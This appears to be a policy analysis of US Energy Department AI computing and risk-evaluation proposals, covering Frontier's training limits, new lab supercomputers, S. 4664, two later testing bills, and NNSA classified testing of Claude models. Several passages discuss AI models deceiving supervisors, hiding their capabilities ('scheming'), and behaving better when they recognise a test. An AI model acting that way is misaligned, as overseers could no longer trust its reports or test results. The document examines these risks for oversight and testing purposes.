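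The National Science Foundation has its own program to give researchers computing power for AI. When Manchin raised the overlap at the September 2024 hearing of the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, Fu said the department was contributing to that program. The department had extended the life of Summit, an older Oak Ridge supercomputer, and opened some of its testbeds. Gleason added that Oak Ridge pairs new users with specialists who know both the machine and the science, which a company renting out computers would not normally do.

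### Why a physics computer is awkward for language models

A physics simulation usually stores each number in 64 bits, because small rounding errors can grow over millions of steps. Neural networks can be trained with 16 bits or fewer, because each training step is only a rough correction and later steps can repair its errors. Chip designers must choose how much of the chip to give to each kind of arithmetic. Frontier's graphics processors (GPUs), which do many calculations at once, are about eight times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic as at ordinary 64-bit arithmetic. For Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, the ratio is more than 50. The TOP500 list ranks machines by their speed at 64-bit arithmetic, so a high rank is a poor guide to how fast a machine can train a language model.

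Memory is another difficulty. Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, calculated that training takes at least 14 bytes for each parameter, or 14 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model. This memory holds the parameters, the corrections to them, and a running record that guides later corrections. Each Frontier GPU has 64 gigabytes, so a single copy of the model needs more than 200 of them, and the Oak Ridge team used 512.

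The GPUs then have to exchange results constantly, and Frontier's network is much slower between nodes than within them. A node is one of the roughly 9,400 computers that make up the machine, each with eight GPUs by the team's count. Two GPUs on the same card can send each other 200 gigabytes a second, but GPUs in different nodes can send only 25. The team therefore split each layer of the model across the eight GPUs of one node and arranged 64 nodes in a line, each holding the next two layers.

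This arrangement works like an assembly line. The last node is idle at the start of each training step, and the first node is idle at the end. The ratio of idle time to working time is roughly the number of nodes divided by the number of text samples processed per step. With 64 nodes and 1,600 samples, the ratio is 4%. With 128 samples, it would be 50%.

The software also took a lot of work because the standard programs for training large models were written for Nvidia chips. The team converted the code for AMD chips and got AMD's help with missing components. The trillion-parameter model then ran at 61.2 trillion operations a second on each GPU, or 32% of the theoretical 16-bit maximum, a respectable result on hardware that few people had used to train large models.

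The last obstacle is the queue for computer time. Many users run jobs on a shared scientific computer, and Oak Ridge normally limits even the largest jobs on Frontier to 12 hours. A company training a language model can use the same machine for months. A laboratory can save the model at the end of each job and continue training in the next, but it has to wait in the queue between jobs unless it gets permission to skip ahead.

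### How long Frontier would need

These figures are enough for an estimate of the training time. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word. Two of the six come from running the model forward, and four from working backward to find the corrections. Dash and colleagues assume one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens:

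- **Arithmetic needed:** 6 × 10¹² × (20 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.
- **Realistic speed of Frontier:** 75,000 GPUs × 61.2 trillion = 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.
- **Training time:** 1.2 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4.6 × 10¹⁸) = 2.6 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 300 days.

At the chips' theoretical maximum, it would take 97 days. The calculated time also depends on the amount of text, ranging from 15 days for one trillion tokens to 450 days for 30 trillion.

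The run would take all of Frontier for 300 days, or about 82% of a year, which is more time than INCITE gives to all its winners combined. It would have to be split into about 600 consecutive 12-hour jobs. If all 11 foundation models in Stevens's sketch were this large, they would occupy Frontier for nine years.

Even 300 days is optimistic. The Oak Ridge team measured training speed on at most 3,072 GPUs, about 4% of Frontier, which would take 20 years to finish the run. Using the whole machine would mean training about 147 copies of the model side by side on different text and combining their corrections after every step. In 2023, the largest step the team knew of for an openly released model was 16 million tokens, or about 8,000 samples. At that size, each copy would get only 54 samples per step, fewer than the 64 nodes in its line, so the nodes would be idle more than half the time. By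 the team's rule, 300 days would become more than 600.

Larger steps reduce the waiting, but they can make training diverge, meaning the model's errors grow instead of shrinking. Dash and colleagues call this a major challenge for using a large part of Frontier. The limit on step size has since risen, as Moonshot trained its Kimi K2 model with steps of 67 million tokens.

The team ran the trillion-parameter version for ten steps to measure its speed and did not train a finished model. Gleason's statement to the senators that Oak Ridge had helped to develop software that "can train" such a model was therefore accurate, but the laboratory had shown only that the software worked and had not tested how good the resulting model would be.

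The estimate also assumes that the model uses every parameter to process every token. Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. At the same speed per GPU, Frontier could do that much computation in about eight days, though models of this type rarely run as efficiently. Frontier could therefore probably have trained a model above the bill's trillion-parameter threshold in a few weeks, if the laboratory had chosen this design.

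Commercial clusters are much faster than Frontier. Amazon's Project Rainier, which Anthropic has used since October 2025, opened with nearly 500,000 of Amazon's own AI chips. At the 32% efficiency that Oak Ridge measured, it could finish a training run that would take 300 days on Frontier in about 13 days. Amazon planned to have Anthropic using a million of these chips within a few months, so by 2026 a leading company could do such a run in a week or two.

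### The machines ordered since 2025

The laboratories have since ordered computers that suit AI much better. Some of them replace older scientific machines, and others are mainly for AI.

| Machine | Laboratory | Suppliers | Processors | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD, HPE, Oracle | AMD MI355X | Opened November 2026 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD, HPE | AMD | Delivery planned for 2028 |
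| Equinox | Argonne | Nvidia, Oracle | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Planned for the first half of 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne | Nvidia, Oracle | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | No date when announced |
| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos | HPE, Nvidia | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Mission planned for 2027 |
| Doudna | Lawrence Berkeley | Dell, Nvidia | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Planned for late 2026 |

Lux is the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal between AMD and the department, according to *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026). It entered the list in 14th place in November 2026, well below Frontier. The rank understates its value for AI, because each of its chips is about 13 times as fast as a Frontier GPU at 16-bit arithmetic. A few days later, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) described it as the first live supercomputer of the Genesis Mission. The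 partners originally promised Lux for early 2026.

Solstice would be the largest AI machine at any Department of Energy laboratory, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* describes it as a 200-megawatt second phase after Equinox. NVIDIA (2025) expected Equinox in the first half of 2026. If Lux was the first Genesis machine to go live, in November, Equinox was presumably late.

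The companies put the combined speed of Solstice and Equinox at 2,200 exaflops, nominally more than a thousand times Frontier's. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* warns against comparing this figure with TOP500 results. It works out to 20 petaflops for each of the 110,000 chips (a petaflop is a thousandth of an exaflop), a speed that Blackwell chips reach only with 4-bit numbers and favorable data. In ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, each chip reaches about 2.25 petaflops. At Oak Ridge's 32% efficiency, Solstice could do the 300-day run in about 19 days and Equinox in about 190. Even Equinox, with 10,000 chips, would be faster at this task than all of Frontier, with 75,000.

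Argonne was also installing three smaller AI systems with Nvidia, HPE and World Wide Technology, according to UChicago News' *Department of Energy announces partnership with Argonne, NVIDIA and Oracle*. The two Los Alamos machines follow the bill's division between classified and unclassified computing. Mission is for classified weapons work and Vision is for open research. HPE is building both, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026).

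None of these machines depended on the bill, which had lapsed before the department announced any of them. The 2021 law already required the secretary to upgrade the laboratories' computers for AI research, and in 2024 the department had started the competitions that led to Doudna and Discovery. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* presents the Solstice deal as carrying out President Trump's order on faster permits for data centers. insideHPC's *DOE Launches HPC-AI-Quantum 'Genesis Mission' Research Platform* traces the plan to connect the laboratories' machines back to a 2020 strategy.

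The new deals also shortened the wait for a computer. The department signed the contract for Frontier in 2019 and opened the machine to users in 2023, while Lux took 13 months from announcement to opening. Divyansh Kaushik told the Senate committee that the computation going into AI models had been doubling every six months. At that rate it grows 256-fold in four years, so a machine that took as long as Frontier would be far behind by the time it opened.

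The drawback of this speed is that the department may not get all of the computing time. Under the AMD deal, as a department official described it in October 2025, the companies supply the machines and the capital, the department provides the site, and the two sides share the computing time. It was not clear at the time who would pay for Solstice. The bill as introduced would have authorized enough money to buy such machines outright, so the department could have given all of the time to its own scientists and the public competitions. The reported text had no such sum, so under that version the department would have had much the same reason to share.

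### Building models or adapting commercial ones

At the hearing, Fu argued that the laboratories should train large models themselves. Senator Angus King of Maine had just read out a poem about the committee that ChatGPT had written in three seconds. The poem included a senator from Texas, although the committee had none. Fu replied that the FASST models, unlike ChatGPT, would learn from trusted scientific data and could follow the laws of physics or biology. She gave the example of the electric grid, where a mistake means "lights on or lights off".

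Her point is strongest for models that predict physical behavior. A chatbot is a poor substitute for a surrogate model trained on thousands of fusion simulations, and companies may not want to build one. Manchin told the committee that fields such as nuclear security and genomics did not yet have an established commercial market. A laboratory that owns a model can also examine its parameters and keep the same version for years, so that other researchers can repeat a result. A company may withdraw the model that produced it.

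But a model trained only on good measurements can still give wrong answers under conditions the measurements did not cover, and a grid operator would need to test it wherever it came from. Fu's comparison with chatbots has also weakened since 2024, because general commercial models have become much better at mathematics and science despite learning largely from human writing.

Cost is the main argument for renting or adapting commercial models. Frontier cost about $600 million. If it lasts six years, a 300-day training run uses about $80 million of its value, before electricity and salaries, and other scientists lose the machine for most of a year. Companies spread the cost of training over millions of customers. They also replace their models often, so a laboratory's general model could be out of date by the time it was finished. Argonne's own language-model project, AuroraGPT, began with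 models of about 7 billion parameters, although its partners had talked in 2023 about reaching a trillion.

A laboratory cannot send classified data to a company's servers, but it can use a commercial model for weapons work if the company installs the model on a government machine. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for scientists at the three weapons laboratories. The laboratories still depend on the company for new versions and may not learn what data it used to train the model.

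Much of the disagreement goes away once the two sides specify the kind of model. A laboratory has good reason to build small models for particular physical problems, because it has the data and often nobody else will do the work. It has a weak case for building a general language model, because it would be competing with companies that have more chips and staff and pay better. A scientist can also use both kinds by having a commercial model plan the work and run the laboratory's own simulations and surrogate models as tools.

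The department has moved toward this combination. insideHPC lists Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among the collaborators on the Genesis Mission. According to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), partners committed more than $800 million in July 2026, and a call for applications to a Genesis Open Models Initiative followed in August.

S. 4664 would have allowed most of this, but a secretary could not have relied on commercial models alone. The applications part of section 4(a) calls for adapting foundation models without specifying who must have made them, but the models part requires the secretary to "develop" best-in-class models within three years. A secretary might have argued that further training of a commercial model counts as development. Otherwise, the department would have had to train its own large models even where it could rent better ones.

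## The program to evaluate AI risks

Section 4(c) of S. 4664 would have required the Energy Department to test AI models for danger as well as build them. Under the Senate text, the secretary "shall carry out a comprehensive program to evaluate and mitigate" the safety and security risks of AI systems. The secretary would also have had to develop a taxonomy, or organized list, of the risks relevant to the department's missions. The duty would have covered AI systems in general, so the department could have examined corporate and foreign models as well as its own.

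In September 2023, a month before President Biden signed his AI order, deputy secretary David Turk had already said the department could develop ways to assess and red-team models, according to Nextgov's *Energy officials say their agency can lead the federal approach* (2023).

The energy secretary would have had to consult the secretaries of homeland security, defense and commerce, the director of national intelligence, and the director of the National Security Agency, but none of them would have had a veto. The list omits the health department, although biological threats were among the risks the program would have had to cover. The secretary could still have consulted health officials.

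Some of this cooperation began without the bill. On 20 November 2024, the day after the Energy committee approved S. 4664, the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's body for evaluating AI models, set up a testing taskforce across several departments. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, its members included Los Alamos and several other national laboratories, the defense and homeland security departments, and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop new tests and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

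The House bill of September 2024 had a much smaller version of section 4(c). It would have required a taxonomy, but it listed no risks and created no program to test for them.

### The nine listed risks

The introduced text required the taxonomy to cover at least seven risks, and the reported text raised the minimum to nine. The bill names the risks but no tests, so the tests in this table are examples of what the department might have done.

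| Listed risk | What a test could measure | The department's expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Generating information at a given classification level | Whether cleared reviewers would classify the model's answers | Strong on nuclear subjects, weak on most others |
| Helping to generate nuclear-weapons information | How far the model gets with questions about weapon design | Very strong |
| Helping to create chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, infrastructure or energy threats | How much better people do at a dangerous task with the model than without it | Strong on nuclear, radiological and energy threats, shared with other agencies on the rest |
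| Helping to create malware and other cyber threats | Whether the model can break into a copy of a real system | Strong on power-grid equipment |
| Undermining public trust in AI or in national security | How people's opinions change after they use the model | None in particular |
| Deceiving a person or computer system, or working against their goals | Whether the model's account of its work matches what it did | Little |
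| Acting autonomously against human intentions | Whether the model stays within its limits during a long task | Little, but useful testbeds |
| Vulnerability to data compromise (reported text only) | Whether attackers can extract or corrupt the model's data | Moderate |
| Vulnerability to other emerging risks that the secretary identifies (reported text only) | Depends on the risk | Depends on the risk |

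The department's knowledge is hardest to replace for the nuclear tests, because grading an answer about weapon design requires knowing the right answer, which is secret. A company's staff usually cannot tell whether their model has produced a real secret or plausible nonsense. The NNSA was already testing models for this when the senators wrote the bill.

The first two risks are loosely worded, however. The first covers all classified information, including information about spy satellites and troop movements, so the department would have needed reviewers from the military and the intelligence agencies. The second also covers public information. A model that explains fission from a school textbook is in some sense helping to generate nuclear-weapons information, so the secretary would have had to decide at what point such help becomes dangerous.

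The third risk has a similar problem because it covers any ability to "assist", which a search engine also has. A useful test therefore needs a comparison group. Testers might give the same laboratory-planning task to two groups with similar training, let only one group use the model, and have experts grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. They can replace the dangerous substance with a harmless one that takes similar skill to make. The difference between the two groups' grades estimates how much the model adds to the information people could find anyway.

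Most of the third risk comes from the Biden order's list of threats, but the committee extended it to "other economic, security, or energy threats". Almost any harmful use of AI is some kind of economic or security threat, so the change gave the department less guidance about where to start.

The department's particular strength in assessing cyber threats is its knowledge of the power grid. *Testimony of Helena Fu* (Fu, 2024) describes the department's pilot Energy Threat Analysis Center, where government and industry analysts work together and draw on five of the laboratories. A laboratory could connect real substation equipment to an isolated network and test whether a model can take control of the equipment. The NSA and the Department of Homeland Security know more about attacks on ordinary computers, which is a good reason to consult them.

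Of the risks in the bill, deception and autonomy come closest to the worry that an AI system might escape its operators' control. Both are about behavior, but the bill describes all the risks as "abilities". A model may be very able to deceive but rarely do it, so ability and tendency need separate tests. To test ability, an examiner can instruct the model to mislead a supervisor and see whether it succeeds. To test tendency, the examiner has to give it ordinary work with some reason to cheat, such as a task it cannot complete honestly, and compare its report with the record of what it did. A good result is hard to interpret because the model may behave better when it recognizes a test.

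The department's nuclear history is little help with these tests, because AI companies and outside evaluators can run them without access to government secrets. The laboratories could still contribute by letting a model operate physical equipment, where an unauthorized action would have a visible effect. They would also have had to interpret the bill's odd wording, which counts acting against the goals of "automated systems" as a risk. That would include a model overriding a faulty safety controller, even though its operators might want it to.

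Public trust is the least suitable subject for this program. Researchers can survey people before and after they talk to a model, but the bill does not distinguish a loss of trust caused by false statements from one caused by true statements. A model that accurately describes a failed weapons program might reduce trust in national security. The department would be in an awkward position if it recorded this as a danger, because it ran the weapons program.

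The committee's two additions concern weaknesses in AI systems, whereas the original seven concern what the systems can do to others. Shaun Gleason of Oak Ridge had told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources that an adversary could bias AI models by filling public websites with disinformation that developers would then collect as training data. He said that Oak Ridge, Los Alamos, Pacific Northwest and Lawrence Livermore had set up groups to defend AI systems against attack. Data compromise would also have mattered to the department because it planned to train models on classified data.

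The ninth risk gives the secretary little new power. The list in the introduced text was already a minimum, so the secretary could have added any risk relevant to the department's missions.

### Manchin's description and the text

At the September 2024 hearing, Manchin told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources that the bill would "verify the safety of new large language models". He mentioned the risk evaluation program separately, as a way to respond to security risks. No part of the bill outside that program provides for checking new language models in general. The phrase "large language models" appears only in the section on permits for energy projects, as an example of software that could help officials draft documents.

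Section 4(c) does not guarantee that the department would obtain a new model, have a standard for judging its safety, or finish testing it before release. The department would need the first two to verify that the model is safe, and a test finished after release would be of little use. No developer has to submit a model, and neither a model's size nor a planned release triggers a test.

The section also has no deadline of its own for the secretary to finish the taxonomy or test a first model. The 180-day limit applies only to establishing the central program.

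The bill sets no pass mark for AI models, and Section 4(c) does not require specialists to set one. Testers could have reported that a model answered 30 of 100 dangerous questions correctly, but the bill would have given them no standard for judging whether 30 was too many. Choosing such a number is difficult, and Congress might reasonably leave it to specialists.

The bill also has few rules on sharing results. The secretary's yearly report to Congress would have covered the program's findings, but the bill does not require the secretary to publish them, tell a developer how its model did, or warn other agencies quickly about a dangerous result.

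The secretary would have had no power to stop or delay the release of a model. The strongest word in the section is "mitigate", and what the department could have done to mitigate a risk would have depended on who owned the model. It could have retrained its own models, restricted access to them or kept them on a classified network, but it could only have advised a company to do the same.

Manchin's claim would be fair if he meant the department's own language models, but he did not limit it to them. Senator Lisa Murkowski's office was more careful in its July 2024 announcement, which presented the program as a way "to better inform future decision-making". That is about what the text would have achieved. Fu made a similar case for FASST as a whole in written testimony, arguing that the laboratories would give the government "an independent ability to detect inflection points in model capabilities",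 meaning sudden jumps in what models can do.

Even the duty to run the program would have been hard to enforce. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that courts can compel an agency only to take a discrete action that the law requires. A court could perhaps have ordered the secretary to produce an overdue taxonomy, but "comprehensive" is too vague for a judge to supervise. A secretary who wrote the taxonomy and paid for a few small tests each year would probably have complied. Congress could have objected through the budget or at hearings.

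### A company about to release a strong model

Suppose S. 4664 had become law, and a company has just finished training a model much better at chemistry and hacking than any on the market. The company plans to release it in six weeks.

The company does not have to tell the department that the model exists, though the department might hear about it from a partner or the news. The secretary can then ask to test the model but does not have to, because the secretary's duty is to run a program, not to test any particular model.

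The company can refuse the request or offer the same access its customers will get. Customers' versions normally refuse dangerous questions, so the testers would learn how well the refusals work but much less about the model's abilities. To measure those abilities, they need a version without the refusals, which only the company can supply before release.

If a company agrees to provide its model, the company and the department negotiate terms. The bill requires the secretary to protect the company's information "consistent with applicable laws", but adds no new protection for trade secrets. It also leaves practical questions open, such as whether the testers may keep a copy of the model and who may see the results.

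Suppose the testers find in the fourth week that the model gives novices substantial help in planning a chemical attack. The secretary's duty to mitigate risks would justify an urgent call to the company, and perhaps an offer of laboratory staff to help build a filter. The company might well accept, since it doesn't want to cause a disaster and ignoring the warning would bring terrible publicity. But if it decides its own safeguards are good enough, it can release the model in the sixth week without breaking any rule in S. 4664. Other laws, such as the restrictions on nuclear-weapons secrets, might apply in special cases. Congress might not learn of the finding until the next yearly report.

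If the company refuses access from the start, the testers can buy a subscription on the day of release. If the company publishes the model's weights, the testers can download them and remove the model's refusals themselves. Anyone else can do the same, and the company cannot take the weights back if the tests go badly.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sat on the Energy committee and questioned the witnesses at the 2024 hearing, mainly about nuclear waste and American investment in Chinese AI. On 29 September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would create a compulsory testing program in the Energy Department. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would give the secretary 90 days to establish the program.

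The bill applies to any AI system whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The Biden order used the same measure, which covers different models from the trillion-parameter threshold in S. 4664. The hypothetical 300-day training run on Frontier, at 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, would just exceed the bill's threshold. Kimi K2 has about as many parameters as the model in that run, but its main training run took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3% of the threshold. The secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by resolution.

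The duties of the company with the chemistry model would begin when it took steps to start the training run. It would have to take part in the program and, on request, give the secretary the code, the training data, the weights and details of how it built the model. It could not release the model until it had complied. Each day of violation would cost at least $1 million, with no upper limit. A year of violations at the minimum rate would cost $365 million, or 3.65% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year.

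The bill requires a company to participate in the program and hand over what the secretary requests. It sets no pass mark, so a company could apparently release a model that did badly in every test. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described the fine as a penalty for operating without government clearance, but the bill does not require clearance.

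In practice, the program might work like an approval system. The bill does not define participation, so the secretary could decide that a company has not participated until the tests are finished, and could keep requesting more material. The duties on companies have no separate starting date and would presumably apply at once, while the secretary has 90 days to create the program. Read literally, the bill would bar a company from releasing a large new model during that time, because the company could not take part in a program that did not yet exist.

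The tests would focus more on loss of control than those in S. 4664. They would estimate the likelihood of several kinds of incident, including "scheming behavior", which the bill defines as an AI system deceiving its designers or operators, for example by hiding what it can do. Other incidents involve weapons, critical infrastructure, civil liberties and job markets. The department would have to use red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers and give each participating developer a formal report on the risks and safety measures. Within 360 days, the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, including recommendations on licensing, and update it every year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

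Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out that the bill provides no new money. This is a more serious problem than it would have been under S. 4664, because a shortage of testers in a compulsory program could delay releases for reasons unrelated to safety, whereas in a voluntary program it would mean that fewer models are examined.

The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee, not the Energy committee. Legisletter's *S. 2938* still lists that referral as the latest action. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

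### The Great American AI Act draft

A June 2026 discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would instead give the laboratories a shared and voluntary testing role. Section 401 of the draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would give the energy secretary and the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI, a year to establish a joint testbed program.

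The program's priorities are narrower than the nine risks in S. 4664. It would first examine hacking by autonomous AI, weaknesses in AI software, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, infrastructure and energy threats, using the laboratories' classified testbeds if necessary. This part of the draft omits public trust and deception, although the two agencies could add other subjects. They would also have to consider models trained mainly on biological sequences and develop automated tests that others can repeat, where practicable.

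Developers of foundation models would have the "opportunity to voluntarily test" them. Under the draft, information that a company considers confidential would be exempt from public-records requests, and only the company and the program's staff would have access to it. A company deciding whether to accept an invitation would know more clearly than under S. 4664 how its information would be treated.

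CAISI would administer the draft's compulsory rules, which appear elsewhere in the text. Companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models above 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and undergo audits by private organizations that CAISI licenses. Fines for breaking the disclosure rules would be capped at $1 million a day, whereas Hawley and Blumenthal set a minimum fine. The auditors would judge whether a company has reduced the risks enough for the expected benefits of its model to outweigh them. This test is closer to a pass mark than anything in the two Senate bills, though two auditors could easily disagree on the result.

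The draft also favors Commerce in funding, authorizing $100 million a year for three years for CAISI but no sum for the joint testbed program. CAISI and other agencies would normally have to pay the Energy Department for the use of its computers and experts, but the commerce secretary could waive the charge when a Commerce mission required it. Another clause bars Commerce from using the Energy Department's money, which is hard to reconcile with the waiver because the department would still bear the cost of free computer time.

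### Voluntary and compulsory access

The best argument for compulsory access is that a voluntary program may miss the models that most need testing, because a company that expects a bad result has the most to gain from keeping testers out. Careful companies may also lose customers to rivals that skip the tests and release sooner. A rule that covers every company removes that disadvantage, and it still applies if a company's management changes its mind about testing.

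Hawley and Blumenthal relied mostly on a broader argument about public knowledge. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) said that the risks of AI were growing "unchecked and underreported", and that compulsory submission would ensure real transparency. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argued in ARI's *Sen Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* that if developers are right that AI could surpass human intelligence, Congress has to take federal oversight seriously. The bill serves these aims only partly, because much of the testing would be classified and the government would learn far more than the public.

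Opponents of compulsion worry that it will lead to more regulation. Chemical Facility Security News called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. The description is hard to dispute, since a ban on releasing a product before its maker complies with a rule is regulation. The prediction is also reasonable, because the bill orders the secretary to recommend licensing requirements. According to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025), the White House was warning at the time that regulation could slow innovation and weaken the United States against China.

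Voluntary access also has a practical advantage, because testers need a lot of help from the company's engineers, who know how to switch off the model's refusals, which tools it works best with, and when a poor score comes from a mistake in the test. The law can force a company to hand over files much more easily than it can force its engineers to be helpful. Fu told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources that the NNSA had been evaluating companies' private models since before the Biden order, so some companies were willing to cooperate without a legal duty. She did not say how many had refused or what conditions the others had set.

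Theft is another concern. If the energy secretary requested the weights of every large American model, a single break-in could expose all of them. Kaushik had the same worry about FASST's classified models. A law could reduce the danger by letting testers work on each company's machines, but then the testers could not safely ask classified questions.

The department would also have a conflict of interest, whether access to models was voluntary or compulsory. S. 4664 would have directed the secretary to seek partnerships with the kind of companies whose models the department would test, and the laboratories have since come to depend on such companies for computers and software. After a harsh finding, a company could end its partnership with the department and, if access were voluntary, refuse further tests.

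The case for mandatory testing is stronger for some risks than for others. Companies and independent evaluators can test for deception, and the methods change so quickly that a test fixed by law might soon be useless. But only the government can grade a test of nuclear-weapons knowledge, because it holds the answers. That test also does not require a company's source code or training data. Congress could require large developers to let the department run this one test before a release, with a time limit after which the company could go ahead. Without the limit, an understaffed department could block a release by not finishing the test.

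## Testing AI models with classified nuclear knowledge

Most of the right answers in a test of nuclear-weapons knowledge are Restricted Data, the Atomic Energy Act's term for information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of these materials to generate energy. Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, unless the government has declassified it, whereas most other government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it.

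Read literally, the act also covers what a language model writes. If a model derived a weapon detail from published physics, its output would be Restricted Data even if it had been given no classified information. The government took a similar position in 1979, when it sued to stop *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that drew largely on public sources. A judge blocked the article for about six months. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no higher court decided how broadly the rule applies.

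The weapons laboratories had already tested what people could learn about weapon design from public sources. In the 1960s Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb using only published information. When the physicists wanted to run an experiment, they described it, and the laboratory's weapon designers told them the likely result. After about three years they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. Tests of an AI model's nuclear knowledge work in much the same way, with the model in place of the physicists.

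### How a classified test works

The people who write the questions and judge the answers need clearances for Restricted Data, and a clearance from another agency does not automatically cover it. Helena Fu told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources that the NNSA pairs data scientists with nuclear and radiological experts. The data scientists also need clearances if they see the answers. Most of the AI company's engineers don't have clearances, so they can help install the model but usually cannot watch the test.

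The testers cannot type their questions into a public chatbot, because the questions may give secrets away. A weapon designer who asks about one measurement and not another reveals which one matters, and the company's servers keep a record. The testers therefore need a copy of the model on a classified network, either in a cloud service approved for classified data or on one of the laboratories' classified computers. A model on an isolated network cannot search the web or use the company's other online tools, so it may do worse than the product customers use.

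The company also takes a risk, since anyone who copies the model's weights has the model. If the test runs in a commercial cloud, the company can keep the weights encrypted and let the testers only send questions and read answers. If a laboratory holds the weights, the company depends on the laboratory's security and on a contract that limits who can use them and for how long. Storage drives that have held secrets don't normally leave a classified site, so the laboratory would usually destroy its copy instead of returning it.

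A fixed set of questions lets the NNSA compare models. An expert who questions a model freely can follow up on a promising answer and may find problems that the fixed set misses. The fixed questions have to stay secret, even if they contain no weapon data, to keep them out of models' training data.

The graders have to decide whether an answer is correct, whether it goes beyond publicly available information, and whether it would help someone build a weapon. They often cannot even tell the company that an answer was right, because this would confirm the model's guess. A transcript that looked harmless before grading can become sensitive afterwards.

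A classification reviewer then decides what can leave the secure site. According to Anthropic's May 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4, the NNSA gives the company only high-level metrics and guidance. This is enough to warn the company of a problem, but makes the problem hard to fix precisely. An engineer who knows only that the model is too helpful on some broad subject, and not which answers were dangerous, may have to make it refuse many harmless questions.

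### The tests of Claude

Fu told the senators in September 2024 that the NNSA had been focused on AI safety and security since before Executive Order 14110. She said it had been evaluating both open and proprietary models "for some time now", but did not say when it started. Open models are easier to evaluate because the laboratories can download the weights without permission. She did not name the proprietary models, but they presumably included Claude models, which the NNSA had been testing since April 2024 under a partnership with Anthropic.

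That partnership is the best-documented case of classified nuclear testing. The NNSA began by red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). It then red-teamed Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a further pilot that was to run until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top-secret environment. It arranged the pilot through its existing partnership with Amazon's cloud business.

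Both models were already on sale when the NNSA tested them. Claude 3 Sonnet, which was not the strongest model in its family, came out in March 2024, a month before the red-teaming began. The tests could still help Anthropic with later models and with monitoring.

After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic began building a safeguard. Anthropic describes it as a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations into concerning and benign ones. The NNSA supplied a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read.

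The list solved much of the secrecy problem because the classifier only has to recognize the kind of question that someone building a bomb would ask, and it can do that without information about how a bomb works.

To test the classifier, Anthropic needed conversations whose correct labels it knew. It did not want to give users' conversations to a national-security agency, and the NNSA could not share classified examples. Anthropic therefore used sample prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

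### What the classifier's numbers mean

The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. The missed prompts were therefore 5.2% of the concerning ones and 3.8% of the whole set, so about 73% of the test prompts were concerning (3.8 ÷ 5.2). If there were 300 prompts, about 220 were concerning and 80 benign, and the classifier missed about 11.

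Eighty benign prompts are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of benign conversations would have a 5% chance of flagging none of the 80. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used the artificial prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. If the same prompts served both purposes, the scores would be too high.

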